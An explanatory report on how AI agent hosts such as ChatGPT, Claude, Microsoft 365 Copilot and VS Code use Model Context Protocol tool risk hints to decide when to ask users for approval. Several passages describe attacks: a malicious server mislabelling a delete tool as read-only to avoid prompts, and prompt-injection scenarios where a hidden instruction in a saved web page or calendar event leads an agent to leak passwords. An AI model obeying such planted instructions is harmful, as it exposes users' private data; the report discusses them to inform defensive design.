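# How AI agent applications use tool risk hints when deciding whether to ask the user

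## What the hints say and where the host decides

An AI agent application is a program in which a language model can act on other systems as well as answer questions. The model acts through tools, which are functions that other software offers it, along with descriptions, for tasks such as looking things up, writing files, sending messages and changing records. Many of these applications connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Because some tools can delete files, the application needs a way to tell which calls can run immediately and which should wait for a person's approval. MCP has four optional labels that can help with this decision. Developers decide how their applications use the labels, and they have chosen differently.

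### A tool call from start to finish

In MCP, the host is the application the user works in, such as ChatGPT, the code editor VS Code or the command-line agent Codex CLI. A server is a program that offers tools to a host and runs either on the user's own machine or as a remote service. The host contains one client for each server, which carries messages between them. The specification often uses "client" to mean the whole host side, so its rules for clients are in practice rules for hosts. The host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026).

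A server for personal notes might have four tools. `search_notes` finds notes, `add_note` writes a new one, `send_note` emails a note to an address, and `delete_note` permanently erases one. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description, arguments and any hints. A user then asks the model to clear out old shopping lists. The model picks `search_notes`, reads the results, and then picks `delete_note` with the identifier of one list. The note still exists, because the model has produced only a tool name and some arguments. The host can now send the server a `tools/call` request, refuse, or show an approval prompt, which holds the call until a person allows or denies it.

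The message flow in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has no approval message between the model's choice of a tool and the `tools/call` request. The request contains the tool's name, its arguments, and some data about the protocol version and the client. A server therefore cannot tell from a standard request whether anyone approved it, and the decision about whether to ask the user takes place entirely inside the host.

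MCP servers can also send the user questions through the host during a call, a feature called elicitation. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), the server returns an interim result with its question, and the client retries the call with the answer. Elicitation does not replace an approval prompt, because the question comes from the server and the host has already allowed the call.

### Four hints and their defaults

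The hints travel in the answer to `tools/list`, in a field named `annotations`. A careful author would describe `delete_note` like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Permanently delete one note",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The definitions stand in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a set of Python types that the project generates from its schema:

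- `readOnlyHint` is true if the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint` is true if the tool may make destructive updates, and false if it only adds things. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint` is true if a repeated call with the same arguments has no additional effect. The default is false.
- `openWorldHint` is true if the tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does, and false if its domain is closed, as with a memory tool. The default is true.

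`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false. A tool that changes nothing can't be destructive, whatever value its author gave `destructiveHint`.

The hints first appeared in the specification's revision of 26 March 2025. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to them. The roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) gives a target date of 30 March 2027 for the next revision.

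The table below shows how the notes server looks to a host when all four tools are fully labeled. The last row applies to any tool whose author supplied no hints.

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| `add_note` | false | false | false | false |
| `send_note` | false | false | false | true |
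| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false |
| Any tool without labels | false | true | false | true |

The entry for `send_note` is debatable. Sending an email only adds a message, so it is not destructive as strictly defined, but it can't be undone. The four hints can't express this. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes two candidate hints to fill the gap: a `reversibleHint`, which would distinguish moving something to the trash from erasing it, and an `egressHint` for tools that can send data outside the system.

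Without labels, `search_notes` and `delete_note` both count as destructive, unsafe to repeat and open to the outside ("open-world"), which overstates the risk of all four tools. Setting only one label can still leave a tool misclassified. `search_notes` still counts as open-world if the author sets only `readOnlyHint: true`, and `add_note` counts as destructive if the author sets only `readOnlyHint: false`.

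All this presumes that the host applies the defaults, and the Python types do not do it for the host's programmers. A missing hint arrives as an empty value, and the default appears only in the comment beside the field. The consequences depend on the host's rule. Here are three simple rules a host might have, with the tools that would trigger a prompt under each:

| Host's rule | Full labels | No labels, defaults applied | No labels, missing treated as false |
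|---|---|---|---|
| Ask unless read-only | add, send, delete | all four | all four |
| Ask if destructive | delete | all four | none |
| Ask if destructive or open-world | send, delete | all four | none |

Asking unless the tool is read-only is robust to missing hints, because `readOnlyHint` defaults to false. A host that asks only on an explicit `destructiveHint: true` goes from four prompts to none, and runs an unlabelled `delete_note` without asking the user. The same rule also lets a fully labelled `send_note` run without asking. A host can also make the opposite mistake and prompt for a search, if it fills in `destructiveHint: true` without first checking `readOnlyHint`.

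*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 blog post by Model Context Protocol contributors, reports that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults.

### Two rules, neither of which assigns a prompt to a hint

The specification has two rules that bear on approval. A person, the "human in the loop", SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients MUST consider hints "to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". In technical standards, MUST marks a requirement, while SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason.

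The tools page of the Model Context Protocol also recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, show when one runs, and present confirmation prompts. Applications should ask before "sensitive operations" and show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent accidental or deliberate data leaks. All of these are marked SHOULD, so they are recommended but not required, and the page leaves developers to decide which operations are sensitive. It also doesn't require any particular interaction model.

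Neither rule links a particular hint to a particular prompt. A host that asks the user before every call and never reads a hint complies with both. So does a host that skips the prompt for read-only tools from servers it has reason to trust, as long as the user can still step in. A host that runs every call without asking and gives the user no way to stop one goes against the recommendation but breaks no requirement.

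This means MCP provides no standard for comparing when hosts prompt. A host doesn't violate MCP by prompting before `search_notes` or by not prompting before `add_note`, so its prompting can be wrong only by its own stated rule. In this report, over-prompting means asking the user when the host's rule says it won't, and under-prompting means not asking when the rule says it will.

### What use is a flag that the host cannot trust?

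The distrust rule came out of a debate about whether hints were worth having. While the proposal was under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, said the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". For example, a malicious author of the notes server can label `delete_note` as read-only, and a host that skips prompts for read-only tools will then run it without asking the user.

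Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even `title`, which is only a display name. According to the Model Context Protocol contributors, the compromise was to call every property a hint, require clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server.

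According to a comment in the Model Context Protocol's Python types, clients should never base tool-use decisions on hints from untrusted servers. This applies even to hints that mark a tool as risky, although a false `destructiveHint: true` only leads to a needless prompt, while a false `readOnlyHint: true` may lead to the user losing a note. A host loses little by discarding these hints and treating the tools as unlabelled, because the defaults already make every unlabelled tool destructive.

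The weak point of the compromise is what counts as a "trusted" server. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to believe their labels, but someone who installs a server found on the internet does not. According to the contributors, most clients trust any server the user has installed, which would leave almost no servers for the distrust rule to apply to.

Even accurate hints don't capture the risks of combining tools, because each hint describes one tool in isolation. The programmer and writer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft, because a language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a text. The notes server alone could provide all three.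 Suppose the user has saved a web page as a note, and the page contains a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. `search_notes` brings the instruction and the private notes into the conversation, and `send_note` sends the data out. The hints on `search_notes` are still accurate, because the tool is read-only and, as the term is usually understood, closed-world. Researchers have demonstrated a similar attack using a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that executes code on the user's machine.

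The maintainers of tool risk hints have not settled how the hints should relate to trust and human approval. An interest group with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI took up the question in April 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists this question along with whether hints should be able to change between calls, and it names four draft proposals. The group can only recommend changes.

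### The order in which a host may consult its inputs

Hints are one input among several, and their influence depends on what the host checks before them. A host with every kind of control might handle the call to `delete_note` in this order:

1. It checks organisation policy, the settings that an administrator has fixed for all users. If the company has barred the notes server, the matter ends here.
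2. It looks for a deny rule, a setting that either blocks a tool or always forces a prompt for it.
3. It looks for a saved approval, an earlier "allow" from the user that may cover a session, a workspace or all later calls. An allowlist of tools, servers or commands has the same effect.
4. It reads the hints. `destructiveHint: true` may send the call onward for review, where `readOnlyHint: true` would have let it run.
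5. It passes the call to a model reviewer, a language model that judges each call and decides whether it runs, is refused or goes to the user.
6. It shows the user an approval prompt.

MCP does not require this order. In practice, hosts skip, merge or reorder steps, and most of the open-source hosts that researchers have surveyed have no approval step.

Because the host reads hints only at step four, a saved approval can let a destructive call run without a prompt. Suppose the user once clicked "always allow" for the whole notes server while running a search. In the order above, the host finds that approval at step three and runs the call to `delete_note` before checking the tool's destructive label. A host that reads hints first could ask again for destructive tools and keep the saved approval for the rest. Hints can affect the decision most on the default path, a fresh installation where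 the user has changed no settings and saved no approvals, because steps two and three then have no user choices to apply.

A host can also combine inputs instead of considering them one at a time. The Model Context Protocol contributors give the example of a policy engine that blocks open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. This rule would block `send_note` after the agent searches the user's notes but allow it in a new session. The hints do not have to be perfectly reliable if the engine checks them against other signals.

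### Approval, availability and sandboxing

Availability, which is easy to confuse with approval, determines whether the model has a tool at all. Under the current specification, a server's response to `tools/list` can vary with the user's authorisation, so someone with read-only access to the notes receives only `search_notes`. A host can also leave tools out of what it shows the model. In either case, the model can't call `delete_note`, so no approval prompt appears. GitHub has a read-only mode of this general kind, which about 17% of its users enable, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) contributors. As of March 2026, they knew of no MCP client that let users filter tools by hint.

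Sandboxing limits what a program can do once it runs, for instance by cutting off the network or confining it to one folder. It doesn't depend on anyone answering a prompt or on the labels being true, so the contributors advise using it, along with network controls, for anything that needs a guarantee. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. But if the notes server is a remote service, a sandbox on the user's laptop can't stop it from deleting data in its own database. The host's last chance to prevent this is a check before the call.

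### What each kind of evidence can show

Vendor documentation describes how a host is meant to behave, and it is often the only account of the settings an administrator controls. It can be out of date, and it may well cover labelled tools without explaining what happens to unlabelled ones. Source code is more useful for that question because it shows which fields the program reads, in what order, and what it does with an empty value. However, readers can check the code only if the developers publish it, and only for a given version. Settings that the vendor changes remotely may not appear in it.

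Surveys of many hosts can show how common an approval step is, but they examine each host only briefly, and their results depend on what the surveyors counted as approval. A live test examines a single host closely. The tester connects a server like the one for notes, with labels set to known values, and watches which calls produce a prompt. A prompt is good evidence of how the host behaves in that version with those settings. A missing prompt is harder to interpret because a saved approval or a model reviewer may have let the call through, and the tester has to rule these out before attributing its absence to the hints.

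User reports reveal failures that nobody thought to test, and sometimes include the exact version and configuration. They cannot show how often these failures occur, because people seldom report a prompt that appeared when it should. Most figures on how often users click "allow", or how often a model reviewer lets a harmful call through, come from the vendors, who have the usage data and choose which of it to publish.

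## Chat products and desktop assistants: what their documentation says

Model Context Protocol contributors have suggested that when a trusted server labels a tool, the host might run it automatically if it is marked `readOnlyHint: true` and ask the user for confirmation first if it is marked `destructiveHint: true`. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all document similar behavior for read-only tools in their chat products. Their descriptions of how destructive tools are handled differ more, and they write least about unlabeled tools.

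### ChatGPT's first rule

In September 2025 OpenAI added a beta setting to ChatGPT called developer mode, which let users connect their own MCP servers and use every tool on them. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025), ChatGPT's built-in tools had mainly read or fetched data until then, and developer mode also allowed write actions.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, which OpenAI still published in June 2026, describes an approval rule based only on `readOnlyHint`. ChatGPT treats any tool without that hint as a write action, and write actions need the user's confirmation by default. If a developer forgets to label the tools, the user has to confirm some harmless calls but loses no notes. The rule does not use `destructiveHint`, so ChatGPT treats `add_note` and `delete_note` the same way, and the user can save an answer to either for the rest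 of the conversation.

ChatGPT displays a READ or WRITE badge to show how it has classified a tool. OpenAI's developer-mode guide does not define the badges, but developers' reports make their meaning fairly clear. Taylor's *Quick Fix* describes a server whose tools only fetched data but which ChatGPT presented as write tools. Adding `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true` fixed this. In an October 2025 forum thread, *Custom MCP connector no longer showing all tools as enabled*, another developer removed the WRITE label with `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: false`. Since the fix worked with either value of `openWorldHint`, `readOnlyHint` was almost certainly responsible.

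A WRITE badge is weak evidence that a tool changes data, because it can also mean that the tool's author left out a label. Users in *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a thread of complaints that ChatGPT disregards correct hints, mention that the badge appears in the details of approval prompts too.

According to OpenAI's *Reference* for app developers, `destructiveHint` marks a tool that may delete or overwrite user data, so that ChatGPT gets explicit approval first. `openWorldHint` marks a tool that publishes content or reaches outside the user's account, so that ChatGPT summarises the impact before asking. The *Reference* also says that the hints "only influence how ChatGPT frames the tool call to the user". That describes `openWorldHint` well, but it describes `destructiveHint` only if ChatGPT was going to ask anyway and the hint changes the wording. It is wrong for `readOnlyHint`, which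 removes the prompt altogether under the developer-mode rule.

OpenAI's definitions also now differ from the protocol's. OpenAI's *Define tools* guidance (August 2026) defines a tool as destructive when it can cause outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. `send_note` is destructive under that definition but not under MCP's, which OpenAI links to as the canonical one. An author who labels `send_note` for ChatGPT has to choose between the two. Setting `destructiveHint: true` is safer for users but causes some extra prompts in other hosts.

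### ChatGPT's permission levels

During 2026 OpenAI replaced the single rule with a set of levels for apps, its name for connections to outside services, including those that run on MCP. In July, OpenAI listed the levels as "Always ask", "Any changes", "Important actions" and "Never ask", each named after what would make ChatGPT ask. The present names, in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, mostly describe what ChatGPT lets through:

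| Level | Reading from an app | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Runs | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Runs if low-risk | Runs if low-risk; otherwise may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Runs | Runs, for actions that the app supports |

The standard selectors for a whole account or workspace don't include "Allow all actions", though it may be available for an individual app or connected account. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* also says that ChatGPT uses "Allow low-risk actions" by default unless another setting takes precedence.

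OpenAI does not define low risk, but it says an action may need more review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending an email, making a purchase, changing sharing settings, and creating, editing or deleting a file or record. These examples cover `delete_note`, `send_note` and `add_note`, which creates a record. If ChatGPT asked the user before every action of these kinds, "low-risk" would cover little beyond reading and would hardly differ from "Allow read actions", so presumably it runs some of them without asking when the context looks harmless. ChatGPT might ask even before running `search_notes`, because a search can expose sensitive information.

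OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* gives a similar account for servers that users connect themselves. Whether ChatGPT asks before a write action depends on the app's permissions and the action's context and potential impact. ChatGPT may block especially risky actions. Users no longer have to turn on developer mode to connect a server, but they must acknowledge a risk warning for each one.

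Neither help page mentions tool hints, so neither has an equivalent of the old promise about unlabelled tools. OpenAI still tells developers to set hints, and ChatGPT probably considers them when judging an action. But the pages don't explain whether calling an unlabelled `search_notes` tool would prompt the user, or whether setting `readOnlyHint: true` would be enough to prevent the prompt.

The change also makes ChatGPT harder to check. Under the 2025 rule, ChatGPT was over-prompting if it asked before running a tool with `readOnlyHint: true`, and under-prompting if it ran an unlabelled tool without asking, unless the user had already approved that tool. Under "Allow low-risk actions", almost any single result is consistent with what OpenAI has written. A tester can still catch clear errors by choosing "Always ask" or "Allow read actions", whose documented behaviour is more definite. The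 newer approach has a safety advantage because it can take into account what a call contains. Hints can't distinguish sending a note to the user's own address from sending it to a stranger, since both use the same tool.

Whether an action reads or writes now affects its availability as well as its approval. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers get full MCP support, while people on the individual Pro plan can connect custom servers only with read and fetch permissions. Deep research, ChatGPT's mode for long investigations, can also use custom apps only to read. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators of managed workspaces enable read and write actions separately. For some apps, they can choose to admit new read actions automatically while holding back new write actions. If ChatGPT sorts actions by `readOnlyHint`, as it did in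 developer mode, a write action falsely labeled read-only could be admitted when the administrator meant to exclude it.

### Workspace agents follow their builder's settings

A workspace agent is a reusable ChatGPT agent that one employee builds and others run, in ChatGPT, in Slack, on a schedule or through an API. The builder decides which actions each agent can take and when it must ask the person running it. App permissions don't govern these agents.

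Workspace agents have a stricter and simpler default than ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, write actions start at "Always ask". For some apps, the builder can change this to "Never ask" or choose a custom setting for particular write actions. OpenAI lists editing a spreadsheet, sending an email and adding a calendar event as examples of sensitive steps for which a builder can require approval. By default, an agent would ask before calling `add_note`, while an ordinary ChatGPT conversation might not.

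Builders can also restrict what a permitted action may do. They describe a limit in ordinary language, such as sending email only to addresses at the company's own domain, and review the rule that ChatGPT generates from it. This would let the notes agent use `send_note` without letting it mail notes to strangers. No combination of MCP's four hints can set such a limit. The rules apply only to what the agent requests, so a rule against searching for "confidential" would not stop a different search from returning a confidential note.

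In these arrangements, one person sets the rule and another answers the prompt. The builder can also attach an agent to a shared account, so a colleague who approves an action does so under somebody else's credentials. OpenAI doesn't explain who answers when a scheduled or API-triggered agent reaches a write action that needs approval. It does say that tasks triggered by an event such as a new email, which are a different feature, pause until the user has reviewed the action.

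### Claude: groups of tools, and an "always" that seems to be a default

Anthropic uses the term "connectors" for the services that users link to Claude. It explains hints most clearly in its review criteria for developers who want to list a connector in its directory, where it writes that a tool's hints "determine auto-permissions in Claude". Read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, and destructive tools "always prompt".

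The help guide for users describes the controls but not the defaults. In an organisation's settings, Anthropic groups a connector's tools by type, such as read-only tools and write/delete tools. An owner can set each group, or a single tool, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Anthropic doesn't say in the guide that hints determine the groups, though the review criteria make that the most likely explanation. In *Claude*, a how-to note from August 2026, Hartherz reports the same two groups in an individual user's settings, along with "possibly other categories".

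Those other categories matter for a tool like `add_note`, which is neither read-only nor destructive. Anthropic tells developers to put `destructiveHint: true` on tools that "modify or delete data", but it is unclear whether adding a note counts as modifying. Anthropic also doesn't explain which category an unlabelled tool falls into. Under MCP's defaults it would count as destructive, but neither document confirms that Claude applies those defaults.

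`destructiveHint` seems to set a tool's starting permission, which the user or owner can then change, so "always prompt" is probably not literally true. In a course for administrators, Anthropic describes write and delete tools as having the same three settings, including "Always allow". Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* quotes Anthropic's description of its Google Drive connector, under which Claude asks by default before sharing, moving or trashing a file, and owners on business plans decide whether members may let these actions run without asking. Claude can therefore trash a file without a prompt if the owner permits it and the member chooses that setting.

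Claude's default for reading may once have been stricter. In 2025 Audiense, a marketing analytics company, told its customers that Claude asked for approval by default every time it tried to access their report data, and showed them how to switch to "Always allow". But Audiense's tools may have had no read-only labels at the time, in which case the same prompts could appear today.

Members can't override limits set by their organisation. For example, an owner can let Claude search email but block it from sending any. On Enterprise plans, an administrator can also limit connectors by role, and Claude then applies the stricter of the owner's and the role's settings. If a member's role requires approval for `delete_note`, Claude still asks even when the owner has chosen "Always allow".

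"Needs approval" may not always mean that the user is asked. Hartherz notes that it allows a tool to run when the user has turned on Auto Mode. Anthropic's help guide points to a separate option that makes Claude ask before every use of a particular tool, both in chat and in Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks. Someone who wants a person to see every call to `delete_note` should probably use that option rather than rely on the group setting.

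### Microsoft 365 Copilot: ask once, then ask about changes

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant for Microsoft's office software. It uses plugins only inside declarative agents, which are versions of Copilot that a developer has configured for a particular job. According to Microsoft, Copilot asks the user to allow or cancel the first time it uses a plugin. After that, it retrieves data with HTTP GET requests without asking for confirmation. For other operations, it asks each time and shows the user the data it is about to send.

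This rule comes from ordinary web interfaces, where Copilot can roughly infer what a request does from its HTTP method. GET retrieves data, while POST, PATCH, PUT and DELETE usually change something. The method doesn't help with MCP, because a client sends every tool call to a remote server as a POST, whether the tool is `search_notes` or `delete_note`. A version of the guidance that covers MCP plugins, which survives in a copy of Microsoft's documentation on another site, uses `readOnlyHint` instead. If the developer sets this hint to true, Copilot stops asking about that tool once the user has accepted the first prompt.

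A tool without the hint probably triggers a prompt on every call, because the call is a POST rather than a GET and the developer hasn't used the override. Microsoft doesn't state this explicitly for MCP. It also documents no role for `destructiveHint`, so nothing in the documentation indicates that Copilot treats `delete_note` more cautiously than `add_note`.

The first-use prompt offers only limited protection against a badly labelled server. The user can reject the plugin, but has to decide before seeing what the individual tools do. If the notes plugin marks `delete_note` as read-only, a user who allows the plugin in order to search also allows it to delete notes without another prompt. Microsoft does not mention any check on the hint at this point.

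Developers can also write the text of the confirmation prompt. If they don't, Copilot uses the function's description. A developer who supplies a misleading hint can therefore also supply misleading text for the prompt, and the user's best chance of spotting the mismatch is the data shown there.

Microsoft's rule was stricter in July 2025, when Copilot asked before sending any data to a plugin. The prompt normally included an "always allow" option for GET operations but not for the four methods that make changes. Copilot now needs one approval for a plugin, rather than at least one for each read operation.

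### Two smaller assistants with opposite defaults

Documented defaults can differ widely among less well-known products. Unify's assistant, which connects to business apps, labels tools "Can change data", "Destructive", "Sensitive data", "Bulk data" and so on. By default, the user must confirm before a risky tool runs, but they can change the policy for each tool or apply a preset that lets read-only tools run without confirmation. The labels for sensitive and bulk data cover risks that MCP's hints leave out. For example, a tool that exports every note is read-only under MCP, but a user may well want to know before it runs.

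Auxilia, a platform for building agents, sets every tool to "Always allow" when a builder first attaches an MCP server to an agent. This default applies even to tools accurately marked `destructiveHint: true`. Auxilia advises builders to review the list and tighten the write tools before giving the agent to users. The default saves builders a lot of setup, but it relies on them to notice a tool such as `delete_note` before anyone uses the agent.

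### What a directory's review adds to a hint

MCP's rule on untrusted servers leaves each host to decide what makes a server trustworthy. One possible basis is a listing in an app directory, a catalogue from which users install connections. The directory's operator can refuse servers whose labels are missing or false, so a host reading a hint does not have to rely only on the server author's claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such directories.

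OpenAI's submission form rejects a server unless every tool sets three of the four hints (`readOnlyHint`, `openWorldHint` and `destructiveHint`) to true or false, according to an error message that a developer posted in *MCP submission blocked*. OpenAI also asks for a detailed justification of each value, according to its *Plugins* documentation, which lists incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. Tools in the directory therefore always have values for these three hints, and a host doesn't have to decide how to treat missing ones.

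Reviewers also check whether the hints are accurate. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection on the grounds that the hints "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". If the server requires a login, OpenAI asks for one to a demonstration account with sample data so that reviewers can test the tools. OpenAI's standard for `readOnlyHint` is stricter than MCP's definition, requiring that the tool have no side effects and be safe to retry. A tool that sends data outside the current boundary must count as a write action, so `send_note` can't be marked read-only. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to everything in the ChatGPT directory, which also serves Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

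Anthropic asks for less detail. Its Software Directory Policy calls for a title and all applicable hints, "in particular" `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. According to an Anthropic checklist, the submission portal flags any tool that lacks a title and one of those two hints. Missing hints account for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's FAQ *What is MCP?*, which was current in April 2026. The FAQ's sample may add to the problem because it puts `readOnlyHint` beside the tool's name, whereas MCP expects it inside the `annotations` field. A host that follows the protocol would treat such a tool as unlabelled.

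Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, such as a general `api_request` tool with the HTTP method as an argument. This rule about splitting tools may do as much for accuracy as the labels themselves, because no single value of `readOnlyHint` can be right for a mixed tool. Marking it read-only can let deletions run without a prompt, while marking it as a write tool means users get a prompt for every search.

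A connector's label indicates how much Anthropic has checked it. By default, Anthropic scans a server automatically and lists it as a Community connector. It may later promote connectors it considers highly useful to Verified, after reviewers have run a functional test to check that each tool works. It is less clear whether reviewers also compare each tool's effects with its hints, although the published criteria apply to both kinds of listing. Claude runs the tools the same way under either label, so the extra review doesn't affect when it prompts the user.

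Both directories also exclude some of the most dangerous tools, regardless of their labels. Anthropic does not accept connectors that transfer money or other financial assets, and OpenAI prohibits plugins that transfer money or make investment trades.

Developers can change a remote server's code after it has been reviewed. OpenAI partly addresses this in managed workspaces. Once an administrator has approved a custom server, ChatGPT uses a frozen snapshot of its tools and inputs, and the administrator must review any changes to these before they take effect. That should stop a developer from quietly adding a tool, but it can't stop them from changing the code behind `search_notes` so that it deletes things.

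The gap is larger for servers outside the directories. ChatGPT and Claude users can connect custom servers that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reviewed, and both companies warn them to connect only servers they trust. Neither company documents a rule that gives less weight to hints from unreviewed servers. Both products appear to treat a server as trusted once the user connects it, which the MCP contributors also observed about most clients.

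### Documented default paths compared

The table covers the first call in a fresh installation, and also covers later calls when the maker treats them differently. "Silent" means the maker's documentation gives no answer.

| Product | Read-only tool | Unlabelled tool | Destructive tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, developer-mode rule (from 2025) | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| ChatGPT conversations, current default | Runs if low-risk | Silent | May ask or refuse |
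| ChatGPT workspace agents | Silent; the stated default covers only write actions | Silent | Asks |
| Claude, chat and desktop | Can run without asking | Silent | Asks |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks on the plugin's first use, then runs | Asks on first use; silent on later MCP calls, which probably prompt | Asks on first use and probably on later calls; silent on `destructiveHint` |
| Unify | Asks if tagged as risky | Asks if tagged as risky | Asks |
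| Auxilia | Runs | Runs | Runs |

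## Code editors and coding agents: what their documentation says

Coding agents edit files and run terminal commands with built-in tools, so their documentation mostly covers approval for those tools. It says less about MCP tools and very little about hints. Microsoft explains what two of the four hints do in its code editor, VS Code. However, the explanation covers only one of the programs that can run an agent in the editor, and Microsoft will remove that program in February 2027.

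### One editor, several sets of approval rules

VS Code added support for tool hints in spring 2025, soon after they entered the MCP specification. Kirschner (2025), in *Beyond the tools, adding MCP in VS Code*, presented the hints as details that would improve the agent's behaviour and the user's understanding, but didn't mention approval prompts.

What happens to a tool call now depends on the agent runtime, the program that passes messages between the model, the tools and the user. Microsoft calls it a "harness", and VS Code's *Choose an agent harness* lists four:

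- Local is the editor's own built-in runtime. Its agent stops working when the user closes the editor window.
- Copilot is the runtime that Microsoft recommends for everyday work. It uses the Copilot SDK, a software kit shared by the products in GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Its sessions can continue after the window closes.
- Claude uses Anthropic's agent software.
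- Codex uses OpenAI's coding agent.

The name "Local" is misleading because the other three can also run on the user's machine. Microsoft is about to remove Local.

Choosing a different model doesn't change the runtime, so someone who picks a Claude model in a Copilot session still gets Copilot's approval rules. The quickest way to find out which rules apply is to check the start of the chat title, where the editor shows the active runtime.

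A conversation can also move from one runtime to another. If the user moves a Local session to Copilot, the history is kept, but VS Code's documentation warns that tools and permissions might change. Where an organisation requires the Copilot runtime, the editor can move a Local conversation there as soon as the user opens it. The user of a notes server could therefore see different prompts in the same conversation, even though the server, its hints and the user's settings haven't changed.

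### Local sessions: a prompt before the call and a review after it

According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, in Local sessions `readOnlyHint` affects whether the editor asks by default before a tool call, and `openWorldHint` affects whether it asks the user to confirm the tool's result. Microsoft doesn't state which value has which effect. Presumably, a read-only tool runs without a prompt, and the user has to review an open-world tool's result before the model sees it.

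On that reading, `search_notes` runs without a prompt, and its result goes straight to the model because the server has labelled the tool closed-world. `add_note` and `delete_note` both trigger a prompt before they run, and the editor has no documented reason to treat them differently, since Microsoft gives `destructiveHint` no role in the decision. `send_note` also triggers a prompt, and the editor may hold its result for review because the tool is open-world.

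If the editor applies MCP's defaults, which treat an unlabelled tool as open-world and not read-only, the tool would get both checks: the prompt before the call and the review of the result. Microsoft doesn't state whether the editor uses these defaults. If it treated a missing `openWorldHint` as false, it would still prompt before the call but skip the review.

According to VS Code's *Use tools with agents*, some confirmation prompts in Local sessions let the user edit the tool's inputs. A user who notices the wrong address in a `send_note` call may be able to correct it and then allow the call. In Copilot sessions, ordinary tool confirmations can't be edited, so the user has to reject the call and tell the agent what to change.

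### Why a result might need its own approval

Asking the user before a tool call helps prevent harmful actions, such as erasing a note or mailing one to a stranger, but it offers little protection against what the tool returns. The user approves a search before anyone has seen the results, which may contain instructions that an attacker has planted for the model (prompt injection). Reviewing the results gives the user a chance to catch such instructions before they enter the conversation.

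VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes two approvals for each web address that a Local session fetches. Approving the request lets the editor contact the site, and this check is meant to stop data from going to a site the user doesn't trust. Approving the response lets the page's content into the conversation. If the site is on the user's list of trusted domains, the editor skips the first approval but still requires the second, unless the user has separately turned that off. The second check is still useful because a site that is safe to contact can carry text written by strangers, as forums do.

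For MCP tools, the editor has to decide which results need review from `openWorldHint` alone, which is a poor guide. The labels on the notes server are accurate under MCP's definitions, but with them Local would review the result of `send_note`, which is probably just a confirmation that the message was sent. It would not review the result of `search_notes`, even if one of the notes is a saved web page with a hidden instruction in it.

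A server's author can compensate by labelling tools according to who wrote the content they return. A pull request to GitHub's MCP server does this by adding `openWorldHint: true` to about 60 read-only tools that return user-generated content. Of these, 11 list or fetch records and files from automated builds (workflows, runs, jobs and artifacts). According to its description, the change is meant to let hosts tell users that the content may be untrusted and ask for approval before running the tool. In a Local session, the user would more likely be asked after the tool had run, because `readOnlyHint` governs the prompt that comes before.

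The pull request changes nothing for a host that applies MCP's defaults, because a missing `openWorldHint` already counts as true. It matters for hosts that treat a missing value as false. The notes server's author, however, explicitly set `openWorldHint` to false for `search_notes` and would have to change it to true to get the review.

Reversing it would require the user to review the results of every search, including searches that return only the user's own shopping lists. People who see the same question dozens of times a day may stop reading it or turn it off for the whole server.

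It could also confuse other hosts. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT uses `openWorldHint` to flag the risk of data going out, while the review in Local sessions checks for hostile text coming in. `search_notes` could bring in hostile text and `send_note` could send data out, but the hint uses the same value for both risks. The proposed `egressHint` would separate them, if hosts adopted it.

### Copilot sessions: a hint is not a permission

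Microsoft promises much less about how hints affect approval in the Copilot runtime. VS Code's guide for server authors explains that approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and any existing approvals. Some calls may run without a prompt, but server authors can't rely on `readOnlyHint` to prevent one. Microsoft describes hints as information about what a tool does, "not permission grants".

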